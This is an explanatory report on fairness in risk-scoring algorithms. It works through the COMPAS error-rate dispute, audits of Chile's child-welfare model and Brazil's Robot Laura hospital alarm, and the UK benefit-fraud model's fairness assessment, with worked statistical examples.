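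false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − false negative rate).

With the Broward counts, the three factors are

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The formula necessarily fits the numbers because it is a rearrangement of the table, but it separates the causes of the gap. The Black false positive rate is 1.91 times the White one. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and the tool's higher catch rate among Black reoffenders (72% against 52%) contributes a factor of 1.38. The slightly better precision for Black defendants narrows the gap, with a factor of 0.85.

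With different base rates and equal precision, some inequality in the errors was unavoidable. But its size and form also depended on the score and the threshold, so mathematics alone does not explain the gap of 45% to 23%.

### What the theorem rules out

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate in both, though it can match any two of them. In the next table, two of the measures for Black defendants are set equal to the figures for White defendants, and the third is calculated from the identity.

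| Made equal to the White figures | Result for Black defendants | White figure |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and false positive rate | False negative rate of 68% | 48% |
| Precision and false negative rate | False positive rate of 38% | 23% |
| Both error rates | Precision of 70% | 59% |

The first option would miss two thirds of the Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova thinks the third may be the best choice in at least some cases, because accepting a modest difference in precision can bring the error rates much closer together. A court could do this by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants. A flag would then be stronger evidence against a Black defendant than against a White one, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the two defendants differently.

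The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if precision is 100% in both groups, because then nobody is wrongly flagged. It is small when the base rates are close. Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, and the first group's base rate is 40%. Its false positive rate is then 31%. A second group would have a false positive rate of 34% if its base rate were 42%, and 47% if its base rate were 50%. An organisation that attributes a large gap in error rates to the theorem should therefore be able to show a large gap in base rates.

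The theorem is about precision at one threshold, which is not quite the same as calibration. A calibrated score can still have unequal precision, for instance if most flagged people in one group score 10 and most in the other score 5.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, with no threshold. They set three conditions: the score is a calibrated probability in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

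Suppose that, in both groups, people who reoffend have an average score of x and people who do not have an average score of y. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p(1 − x + y). If the two groups have different base rates, this can hold for both only if 1 − x + y = 0. Then y = 0 and x = 1, which means the score predicts perfectly.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The result holds however someone arrives at the scores, so going back to judges who estimate risk by instinct would not remove the conflict, though it would make the errors harder to count.

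### Choosing which errors matter

The argument for calibration is that it lets a judge treat people with the same score alike, whatever their race. If a 7 meant a 60% chance of a new arrest for one racial group and a 40% chance for another, the judge would have to look at the defendant's race to know what the score meant.

Equal error rates matter more to the person being scored. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who do not reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher scores than non-reoffenders in another group. Chouldechova shows that if every flag adds a fixed penalty, Black defendants who do not reoffend receive a larger average penalty than White defendants who do not reoffend. The gap is the fixed penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 30 days in jail, the gap at the Broward rates would be 6.4 days. If a flag instead leads to help,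 such as a place on a treatment programme, a false positive may do no harm, and missed cases become the greater worry.

A good objection to using error rates to test the tool is that a group in which more people have long records and high scores will usually have more false positives, even if the tool estimates every person's risk correctly. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* goes further and calls adjusting algorithms to equalise predictions across races superficial at best and counterproductive at worst. But this objection concerns whether the score is at fault. A county that wants to know what harm its policy does still needs each group's false positive rate, which measures how often the policy burdens people for no reason.

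Choosing the threshold involves a similar judgement. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. By the break-even calculation from the loan example, a court would flag anyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending if it used a ratio of 2.6, and anyone above 6% if it used a ratio of 15. The court cannot use statistics to settle which threshold is right, because the answer depends on how much a day of freedom is worth for someone who would not reoffend.

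Ferrara describes the standard practice in fairness testing as picking one metric and comparing it with a fixed threshold. With COMPAS, the choice of metric in effect decides the 2016 dispute before any testing. Broward's validators could have avoided that choice by reporting the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each race at each score threshold. Readers could then have calculated every measure in the dispute.

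### Arrests in place of crimes

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated a new arrest as a new crime. Like cost in the hospital algorithm, arrest is a proxy, and it is a poor one for many offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives may well have reoffended without being caught.

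This matters more for comparisons between groups when police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, half of whom reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others in both groups, so it is equally accurate for each. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and four fifths of those in group B, where they patrol more. In both groups, flagged and unflagged reoffenders are equally likely to be arrested.

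| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, by actual crimes | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate, by actual crimes | 20% | 20% |
| Precision, by arrests | 37.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate, by arrests | 33.3% | 26.7% |

An auditor with only arrest data would conclude that the tool is too harsh on group A. If the developer then adjusted the tool until flagged people in both groups were arrested at the same rate, the heavily policed group would get higher scores for the same behaviour. A tool can pass Northpointe's test because its scores reflect a difference in policing.

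ProPublica's test is also vulnerable. In the example, undetected offenders inflate the false positive rate more in the lightly policed group. If Broward's police were more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, the true gap in false positive rates could be wider than the reported 45% to 23%. Wrongful arrests would add further error.

Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) found in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* that most research on bias in these tools effectively treats arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a way to estimate the offences missing from arrest records and measure the resulting bias. Such estimates need outside evidence about who commits crimes, and neither ProPublica's table nor Northpointe's reply included any.

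### Validation in 2025 and 2026

Congress has set a stricter standard for the federal prison system's risk tool, PATTERN. Under the First Step Act of 2018, the government must review it every year and publish the results, including a test of racial and ethnic neutrality. This requirement does not cover the products that counties buy. The Department of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* was the fourth review under the Act. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) was the first validation by outsiders and also included a test of neutrality.

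COMPAS is still in use. Severson's study, a draft from January 2026, covers 40,170 bookings between 2021 and 2024 at the jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. Staff use COMPAS to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security, so the outcome studied is misconduct inside the jail rather than a new arrest. The AUC was 0.585, where 0.5 is chance, though Severson notes that using three levels instead of the full score probably lowers it. If medium and maximum security count as flags, COMPAS flagged 57% of the bookings that involved no misconduct, and 17% of the bookings it flagged involved misconduct. After adjusting for length of stay, the study found 240 infractions per 1,000 people held for 30 days in medium security, barely more than the 235 in minimum security.

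Severson supports keeping COMPAS as one part of the jail's classification process, and concludes from similar AUCs that it performs comparably for men and women. Yet among people classified as medium security, women had a higher rate of misconduct, with 284 infractions per 1,000 people held for 30 days, compared with 230 for men. Severson reports results by age and sex, but not by race.

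## Audits of a child-welfare model and a hospital alarm in Latin America

Public agencies and hospitals in Latin America also score people for risk, but outsiders can rarely check how well the scores work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe two audits by their organisation, Eticas, which sells audits and has a nonprofit arm. One examined a national model that identifies children who may need help from social services. The other examined Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to get worse. The Inter-American Development Bank published the hospital audit in full. Eticas delivered the child-welfare audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

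### What the child-welfare model predicts

The model scores 3.9 million children on 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with alerts for children at or above the 95th percentile of risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard keep the country's name confidential, but their description matches Chile's Alerta Niñez ("Childhood Alert"). *AI and Inclusion*, a report by the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, describes a Chilean system with the same number of children, variables and sources. Officials also told the group's researchers that Eticas had been hired with the development bank's money to audit the system. If the two systems are the same, the report can be used to check part of the auditors' account.

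The Chilean model predicts whether a child will enter a programme that separates them from their family. This is much narrower than the description given by New York University's human rights centre, CHRGJ (2022), which says the system calculates how likely children are to face harm or abuse or to drop out of school. The developers tested five targets, all based on contact with the child protection agency, and chose separation because the model predicted it best. In the Chilean version, the separation target also covered teenagers in juvenile detention.

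Separation, like cost in the hospital algorithm, is a measure of what an institution did. A child may suffer serious abuse and stay at home because the agency has nowhere to place them, a judge decides against removal, or nobody reports the case. The auditors concluded that the model directs caseworkers to the children who most resemble the agency's past cases. They recommended telling every user what the score predicts.

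The Chilean developers also checked the scores against deaths from all causes. Of the children aged four and five who died within two years, the single model for all ages had placed 4.8% in the top 5% of risk, about the share expected by chance. For those aged 14 and 15, the figure was 25%. This is a weak test of the model because many of the deaths may have had nothing to do with abuse, but the results give little support for treating the score as a general measure of danger.

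### Why the auditors called it a poverty detector

The auditors compared groups using disparity ratios, which divide one group's rate of high-risk predictions by that of a reference group.

| Group or comparison | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|
| Ages 0 to 3 | 0.77 |
| Ages 14 to 17 | 1.8 |
| Citizens compared with foreign children | 1.62 |
| Indigenous children | 1.0 |
| Non-indigenous children | 0.78 |
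| Information about the mother present | 2.2 |
| Information about the father present | 0.35 |
| Relative with a history at the child protection agency | almost 9 |

By these figures, the model flagged the oldest group 2.3 times as often as the youngest. That could be correct if courts separate teenagers more often, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not give separation rates by age. The Chilean developers also compared a single model for all ages with models trained on one age group. The single model caught 69% of the separated children aged 0 to 3, while the model for that age group caught 74%. For ages 14 and 15, the single model caught 78% and the age-specific model caught 55%.

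The auditors called the model a poverty detector because scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell. Eticas had raised this concern publicly when the system was announced, so it already had a view before the audit. The pattern is also weak evidence by itself, since separation was more common among poorer children in Chile.

The developers' own results are stronger evidence of bias. Among children who were later separated from their families, the models caught a smaller share of those from better-off homes. The developers attributed this to poorer families' greater contact with government services, which gives the models more records to learn from. A child in danger whose parents use private clinics and claim no benefits may appear in few of these records. The developers recommended training staff to expect the models to miss such children, but argued that socioeconomic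 bias was less worrying because a high score led only to an offer of voluntary help.

An agency visit to one child can also make further visits more likely, because it creates a record that raises the scores of relatives. The auditors accept that a family history may reflect real risk, but one cannot tell from the ratio of almost nine how much of it comes from that risk and how much from earlier attention.

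The model flagged indigenous children about 1.3 times as often as others, even though it had no variable for indigenous status. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status only to evaluate the model. They also wanted a better balance between the 40 variables about mothers and the 15 about fathers. Derechos Digitales attributes that imbalance partly to the data source, Chile's early childhood programme, which collects more information about mothers.

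### Children missing from the data

The model flagged citizen children at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. The auditors suspected that the data missed many migrant children, who often lack the national identification number. The difference may therefore not mean that the model disadvantages citizens or that migrant children are safer.

Missing records could produce the whole gap. Suppose, for example, that citizen and migrant children face the same risk, and that the model flags 5% of children with complete records but only 1% of those with missing records. If all citizen children have complete records and 48% of migrant children do not, the model flags 5% of citizen children and 3.08% of migrant children, a ratio of 1.62. Migrant children in danger would then be less likely to get help.

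This is plausible because the Chilean developers replaced every missing value with zero, which for many variables also means that the child does not have the problem. They added columns marking children absent from a source, so the model could partly correct for this, but only if those children's outcomes were recorded properly. An agency that overlooks migrant children will also record few separations among them. The model could then pass a test of false negatives while missing the same children as the agency. Only evidence from outside these records, such as a survey of migrant families, could show how large the error is.

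The developers excluded two other groups from the training data, children aged 16 and 17 and children without information about their parents, but the deployed model scores both. The target required following each child for two years, and the Chilean agency deals only with people under 18, so the developers could not follow a 16-year-old for long enough. They assumed that older teenagers had similar enough risk factors to 14- and 15-year-olds. That may be true, but nobody could check because the test data also stopped at 15. The audit's ratio for "ages 14 to 17" presumably describes only 14- and 15-year-olds, since the auditors calculated it on the test data.

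A related problem is that the score gave large weights to characteristics that were very rare in the data. Only 0.3% of the training records showed substance abuse by the mother, and almost none showed a maternal mental disability. The auditors recommended removing these signals from the statistical model and using explicit rules to reserve places for these mothers' children.

### How many alerts are right

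Most alarms are false when the event they predict is rare, even if the system sounds accurate. Suppose 1% of patients will deteriorate. An alarm catches 80% of them (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the others (its specificity). The first column of the table shows the results for 100,000 patients. Only 7.5% of the alarms are correct. The system classifies 90% of all patients correctly, compared with 99% for a system that never sounds an alarm.

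| Per 100,000 people | Example alarm | Child-welfare model |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 1,000 | 300 |
| Flagged, have the outcome | 800 | 219 |
| Flagged, do not have it | 9,900 | 4,781 |
| Missed | 200 | 81 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 4.4% |

The second column shows the same calculation for the child-welfare model. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated from their families, and the model flagged 73% of them at the alert threshold. If it flags 5% of all children, 219 of every 5,000 alerts, or about one in 23, are followed by a separation.

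Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise the developers for reporting an AUC of 0.94 instead of the 73% detection rate. They are right that a caseworker needs to know that the model misses about one separated child in four. However, they are wrong to say that the rarity of separation inflates the AUC. AUC compares pairs of children, one separated and one not, so it does not depend on how common separation is, and neither does the detection rate. Rarity lowers precision (the share of alerts that are right), which their paper doesn't report. With the same error rates and a base rate of 3% instead of 0.3%, about 32% of alerts would be right. Derechos Digitales likewise found no false positive rates in the Chilean developers' report.

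The model can still be useful with a precision of 4.4%. A flagged child is about 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child, and some flagged children who are never separated will need help with other problems. In Chile, a case manager invites the family to take part, and the family can refuse. Still, a visit from an official who says that a child is at high risk can frighten or stigmatise a family that never asked for help, and Derechos Digitales found no procedure for correcting mistaken flags.

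The figures may also overstate how well the model performs on the children the offices serve. Chile's local offices exclude children who are already in the courts or the child protection network. Records from that network were among the model's best predictors, so the exclusion probably removes many of the cases that are easiest to predict. Performance on the remaining children would have to be measured separately.

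### Robot Laura

Hospital deaths are much more common than family separations, so Robot Laura's alarms are more likely to be right. The system predicts death in hospital from five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period, along with age, sex, ward and length of stay. Each hospital's medical team chooses the threshold. By 2021, the system had processed more than 8.6 million consultations at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics.

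The Inter-American Development Bank's audit, *Robô Laura* (2021), combined interviews, a data protection review and an analysis of 2,874 patient records that the developer supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil. The pandemic limited the auditors' fieldwork. They tested for differences by age and sex, but not by race or income, and excluded seven minors because there were too few to analyse. The table gives the results for adults, with totals and false positive rates calculated from the published counts.

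| | Women 18–39 | Men 18–39 | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 217 | 143 | 2,867 |
| Died | 12 | 20 | 421 |
| Flagged, died | 11 | 19 | 398 |
| Flagged, survived | 17 | 9 | 420 |
| Precision | 39.3% | 67.9% | 48.7% |
| False negative rate | 8.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 7.3% | 17.2% |

The system flagged nearly twice as many patients as died, largely because it flagged anyone with a score above 0.069, a very low threshold. If the scores were calibrated, that threshold would make sense for a hospital that considered a missed death 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The auditors found that the scores overstated the risk, especially in the middle of the range, and recommended better calibration around the threshold. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been successes, because the system was already in use and a patient whom staff saved after an alarm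 would count as a false positive.

The auditors' main conclusion was that Robot Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, and they advised warning hospital staff about it. The evidence is weak. The false negative rate for these women was 1.43 times that of the reference group, men aged 60 and over, but that figure is based on one missed death out of 12. The auditors also reported a ratio of 1.32 for women aged 40 to 59, but the system missed four deaths out of 52 in that group, and one fewer miss would have eliminated the gap.

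They also took the low precision for younger women as a sign that the system underestimated their risk, but low precision means that a larger share of its alarms were false. The system flagged 28 of these women, and 12 died. Most of the precision gap comes from the difference in death rates, which were 5.5% for the younger women and 14% for the younger men. If the system had made errors at the same rates for both sexes, precision for the women would still have been only about 43%. The system had similar error rates for both sexes but unequal precision, which is the reverse of the conflict in COMPAS.

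The base rate also matters when a hospital uses the audit to predict how the system will perform on its own wards. In the audited sample, 14.6% of patients died. TechEmerge's *AI provides early warning of patients at risk of clinical deterioration* reports that mortality fell from 6.36% to 4.39% on the floors that used Robot Laura in a 2019 pilot in Porto Alegre, though such a fall can have other causes. If the audited system's error rates stayed the same at those death rates, its precision (the share of alarms that are right) would be 27% and 20% respectively, compared with 49% in the audit.

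Staff may also face many alarms. *Beyond technology* (2022), a study at a Brazilian hospital complex, extracted 122,703 alarms from the platform. Preselecting the critical ones left 263 urgent alerts.

The auditors also recommended that the developer publish the model's purpose, data and error rates, and train staff on its accuracy for different groups. They suggested a warning whenever a patient belongs to a group with too little data. They found that the system identified patients by bed number, which made it easier to work out who the patients were, and called for stronger protection of the records.

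### Audits that nobody can read

Without access to the child-welfare report, the public cannot tell whether the government accepted its recommendations. Officials told Derechos Digitales that the modelling had not changed significantly and that improving it was not a priority, partly for budget reasons. The ministry also refused to release the age, income or migrant status of the children flagged, saying this could identify them. Yet the model had identified 56.8% of the children receiving help in November 2020. *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*, a page by CSDA, the New Zealand research centre that helped build the model, describes the work as a three-month contract to explore feasibility.

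Eticas also audited a Latin American country's system for matching job seekers to vacancies, and that report is also unpublished. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The few published cases include a court-ordered examination of face recognition in Buenos Aires, which found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the permitted list. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in Telangana, India, but could not get access.

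The count is rough. It includes only the assessments the Eticas team could find, and the team must have counted some series of assessments as single entries, because two series alone would exceed twenty if counted separately. A Chilean university laboratory has assessed more than a dozen public systems, and Eticas itself has assessed thirteen in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

The authors also have an interest in their conclusion that funders should require independent evaluations. Eticas sells such evaluations, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The Chilean report independently supports their account of the target and the missing teenagers, but not the ratios for migrant and indigenous children, which come only from the unreleased audit.

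The broader complaint about secrecy has independent support, at least in Chile. In September 2025, the country's transparency council reviewed access to information, focusing on automated systems that affect subsidies, benefits and public services. It found gaps in what people could learn about these systems, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

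## Britain's benefit-fraud model and its official fairness assessment

The British government has published measurements of how unevenly one of its welfare models treats people, unlike the governments behind the unpublished Latin American audits. The model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people, and refers the riskiest to a caseworker as possible fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the model, concluded in July 2025 that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. But the DWP's figures imply that the model wrongly refers claimants aged 55 to 65 about three times as often as those aged 35 to 44.

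### From a request to a decision

New Universal Credit claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for a repayable advance to cover bills until then. In the year to March 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each, according to its official fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

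The department used to check people's circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. After the department began taking requests online, the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected frauds in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The model was one of several controls that followed, and the department has used it since May 2022.

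The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes how the department uses the model. The model gives each new request a probability of fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who may ask the claimant for more evidence before approving or refusing it. The caseworker does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. Caseworkers also review some low-risk requests picked at random, so a referral does not necessarily mean a high score.

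The model learned from the outcomes of past requests, according to a transparency record the department published in December 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It was therefore trained to predict an institution's decisions, as the Chilean child-welfare model was. If caseworkers refused honest people who could not produce the right documents, the model will have learned to treat similar people as risky. The department also adds the results of new reviews to the training data, which could reinforce such a pattern. Reviewing random low-risk requests is a partial safeguard, because it adds some cases that the model would not have selected.

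Age is the only legally protected characteristic among the inputs. The department says it includes age because it can affect the size of the advance.

### Three years of partial disclosure

The Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* reports that the public first learned of the model from the department's accounts for 2021-22, which described a trial. The government declined to publish the trial's results, arguing in a reply carried by Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* that fraudsters could use the information.

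In February 2024 the department ran an internal fairness analysis. It did not publish the results but wrote in its annual report that they raised no "immediate concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department had not disclosed these disparities in its annual report.

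Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, recommended in January 2025 that the department share the results. Officials briefed the committee privately in June and published a new assessment, covering the year to March 2025, on 17 July.

### Two ratios and a band

The department used two ratios to compare each group with the largest one, such as claimants aged 35 to 44 for age or UK nationals for nationality. The relative likelihood of referral, R, is the share of a group's requests that the model refers, divided by the same share for the largest group. The relative likelihood of correct referral, C, is the share of a group's referrals that end in a refusal, divided by the same share for the largest group, so it is a ratio of precisions.

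The department called a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25. This is the four-fifths rule applied in both directions, since 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8. The department also tested whether each ratio differed from 1 by more than chance would explain.

The department deserves credit for applying the band to referrals, which was a demanding choice. Comparing the shares of people not referred can hide a large gap, as comparing approval rates did for the lender. It approved 98% of one group and 94% of another, so it refused the second group three times as often.

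The department judged a result "good" if R and C were consistent, meaning that they pointed in the same direction. A group that the model refers more often should also have more of its referrals confirmed. The last column of the table gives the department's verdicts.

| Group | Compared with | Referral (R) | Correct referral (C) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 24 | Ages 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
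| Ages 25 to 34 | Ages 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Ages 45 to 54 | Ages 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Ages 55 to 65 | Ages 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Ages 66 and over | Ages 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

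The startling figure of 49.24 concerns very few people. Claimants over 65 can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from tax credits, an older benefit, and they made up 0.1% of the data. The result for claimants aged 55 to 65 is more serious. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as the comparison group, but their referrals were only slightly more than half as likely to be correct.

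### How often the model refers honest claimants

The department did not publish how often the model refers claimants who have done nothing wrong, but the two ratios provide much of the information needed to work this out.

Suppose the model receives 10,000 requests from each age group. It refers 100 from people aged 35 to 44, of which 30 are correct and 70 are mistakes. It would then refer 280 from people aged 55 to 65, of which 17.4% (0.58 × 30%) would be correct, giving 49 correct referrals and 231 mistakes. The older group would have 3.3 times as many mistaken referrals as the younger group.

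In general, if the comparison group's precision is q, a group's relative rate of wrong referrals per request is

R(1 − Cq)/(1 − q).

Since most requests are presumably honest, this is close to the ratio of false positive rates. The department has not published q, so the next table gives the result for three possible values.

| Group | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 24 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
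| Ages 25 to 34 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Ages 45 to 54 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.54 |
| Ages 55 to 65 | 2.93 | 3.30 | 3.98 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.28 | 2.30 | 2.34 |
| Couples | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Reported an illness | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

For ages 55 to 65, the ratio is at least 2.80 for any value of q, because C is below 1. For non-UK nationals, it is always about 2.3. The youngest claimants also face more wrong referrals than the comparison group unless q is above 66%, although the department counted their result as good.

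The results for couples show a flaw in the consistency test. With the same starting figures, the model refers 83 requests from couples for every 100 from single people. Only six of the 83 are correct, against 30 of the 100, so 77 couples and 70 single people face a mistaken referral. Couples face more mistaken referrals than single people whenever more than about 21% of single people's referrals are correct. The department called this result consistent because both ratios are below 1, but the referral rate for couples is only 17% lower than for single people, while the precision is 76% lower.

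The department said it aimed for referral rates to match the amount of fraud in each group. C can't be used to test this because it covers only the requests the model picked out. Multiplying R by C gives a rough check, the relative number of refusals the model produces per request. The result is 0.20 for couples, far below their referral ratio of 0.83, and 2.20 for non-UK nationals, almost the same as their referral ratio of 2.27. By this measure, the model refers non-UK nationals roughly in proportion to the fraud caseworkers confirm and refers couples about four times too often, the opposite of the department's verdicts.

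The standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, equal precision, would also reverse those verdicts. The model meets it for non-UK nationals (0.97) but not for couples (0.24). As with COMPAS, though, equal precision does not protect innocent people equally, and an honest foreign claimant is still more than twice as likely as an honest British one to have an advance held up. The department was right to treat the nationality result as a problem, but it should have treated the results for couples and for people who reported an illness the same way.

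The department withheld the scale of the referrals, but the oldest group's extreme ratio puts an upper limit on it. The model cannot refer more than 100% of any group, so it must have referred at most one in 49 requests, or 2%, from people aged 35 to 44, and at most 5.7% from those aged 55 to 65. Since the 35-to-44 group is the largest and no other sizeable age group has a ratio above 2.80, the model must have referred fewer than 4% of all requests. Most claimants of every age below 66 therefore never have an advance delayed by the model, which matters in judging the total harm but does not make its distribution more even.

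### What the department did not measure

The department tested only age, one of the nine characteristics that the Equality Act protects. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about the others, but the department analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people have responded. Too few of the claimants referred as high risk had responded, so the assessment has no results for sex, race, disability or religion.

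Missing answers are a sound reason for caution. If 60% of referred claimants answer and 20% of those are Black, the true Black share of referrals could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, because the ethnicity of the other 40% is unknown. A 70% response rate would still leave a range of 14% to 44%, so the threshold does not distinguish reliable evidence from unreliable evidence. The department could learn more by contacting a random sample of the people who did not answer. Amnesty International argued in evidence to Parliament, quoted by Trendall, that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

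The department also presents nationality, couple status and reported illness as unprotected characteristics, and warns against using them to draw conclusions about protected ones. It is right that a couple's claim does not prove a marriage and that a reported illness may not legally be a disability. Its case is weaker for nationality, which the assessment describes as "referenced" in the Equality Act but not protected. Section 9 of the Act defines race to include nationality, so the ratio of 2.27 is a disparity within a protected characteristic, even if a split between UK and non-UK nationals is a crude measure of it.

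A "correct" referral means only that a caseworker refused to pay. Suppose 30 of every 100 referrals of UK nationals are fraudulent, and caseworkers refuse exactly those. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 referrals of foreign nationals are fraudulent, but caseworkers refuse those and ten honest people whose foreign documents they cannot verify. Both groups then have 30 refusals per 100 referrals and C is 1, although the model's real precision is a third lower for foreign nationals. There is no evidence that caseworkers do this, but the published figures would look the same if they did, and the model would then be trained on the ten mistakes.

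To measure how much fraud there is, the department would have to investigate a random sample of requests thoroughly. It does something like this for its main benefits, and sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Peter Schofield (2025), the department's permanent secretary (its most senior official), told the Public Accounts Committee in a December 2025 letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that it has no such programme for advances. Instead, the department uses its wider fraud statistics to estimate that fraud and error in advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25.

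Caseworkers already review a random sample of the requests that the model rates as low risk. The department could use their decisions to estimate the fraud that the model misses and the refusal rate in each group, at least for groups with enough cases. It published only a single overall comparison from this sample.

### The case for "minimal concerns"

The Department for Work and Pensions gives other reasons for its conclusion besides the two ratios. A person makes every decision, without seeing the score. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not decide the underlying claim for Universal Credit. Claimants can appeal in the usual way. Checking everyone's evidence before paying would burden all honest claimants, whereas the model lets the department focus on the riskiest requests. The median delay for honest claimants whom the model refers is one day, the same as for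 other fraud checks. The department also found the model 2.9 times as effective at detecting fraud as a random sample.

The best of these arguments is the comparison with checking everyone. Asking fewer than 4% of people for extra evidence is much less of a burden overall than requiring everyone to attend an appointment. But this supports targeted checks in general, not a model that targets them so badly among people aged 55 to 65.

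Human review also limits the harm, since an honest claimant should eventually get the money. But a claimant referred by mistake still has to find and provide additional evidence before the decision, a burden the National Audit Office pointed out. It called older claimants and non-UK nationals "over-referred".

A median wait of one day gives little information about the longest waits. If 60 of 100 honest claimants get their money the next day, 30 after three days and ten after two weeks, the median is still one day. Two weeks is a serious delay for someone who has asked for an advance because their rent is due. The department did not publish the longer waits or break down the delay by age or nationality.

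The department says that it made the random sample by combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample was high-risk, its refusal rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, so the model's rate could be at most twice the sample's. The reported figure of 2.9 would make sense if the department instead took the same fraction of each kind, or weighted the results, so that the sample resembled all requests.

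On that reading, the share of fraud that the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it refers. Since it refers fewer than 4%, it catches less than 12% of the requests that caseworkers would refuse if they reviewed them all, a false negative rate above 88%. Other controls may stop some of what it misses, and a cautious threshold spares honest claimants, but "3 times more effective" still makes the model sound better at catching fraud than it is.

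The advances model's savings are also small. In his letter, Schofield reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. The National Audit Office puts the figure at £4.4 million for 2022-23 to 2024-25. Over the same three years, the department saved an estimated £581 million through Targeted Case Review, a large programme in which staff recheck existing Universal Credit claims, although that programme cost about £358 million. Nobody knows whether the advances model has paid for itself, because the department cannot separate the model's costs from other spending on data analytics.

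The fairness assessment says the model "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud. Schofield's letter estimates this fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024-25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen at all. If it did fall sharply, the model's direct savings of about £1.5 million a year could explain only a small part of the fall. Schofield attributes the larger savings to the department's controls as a whole.

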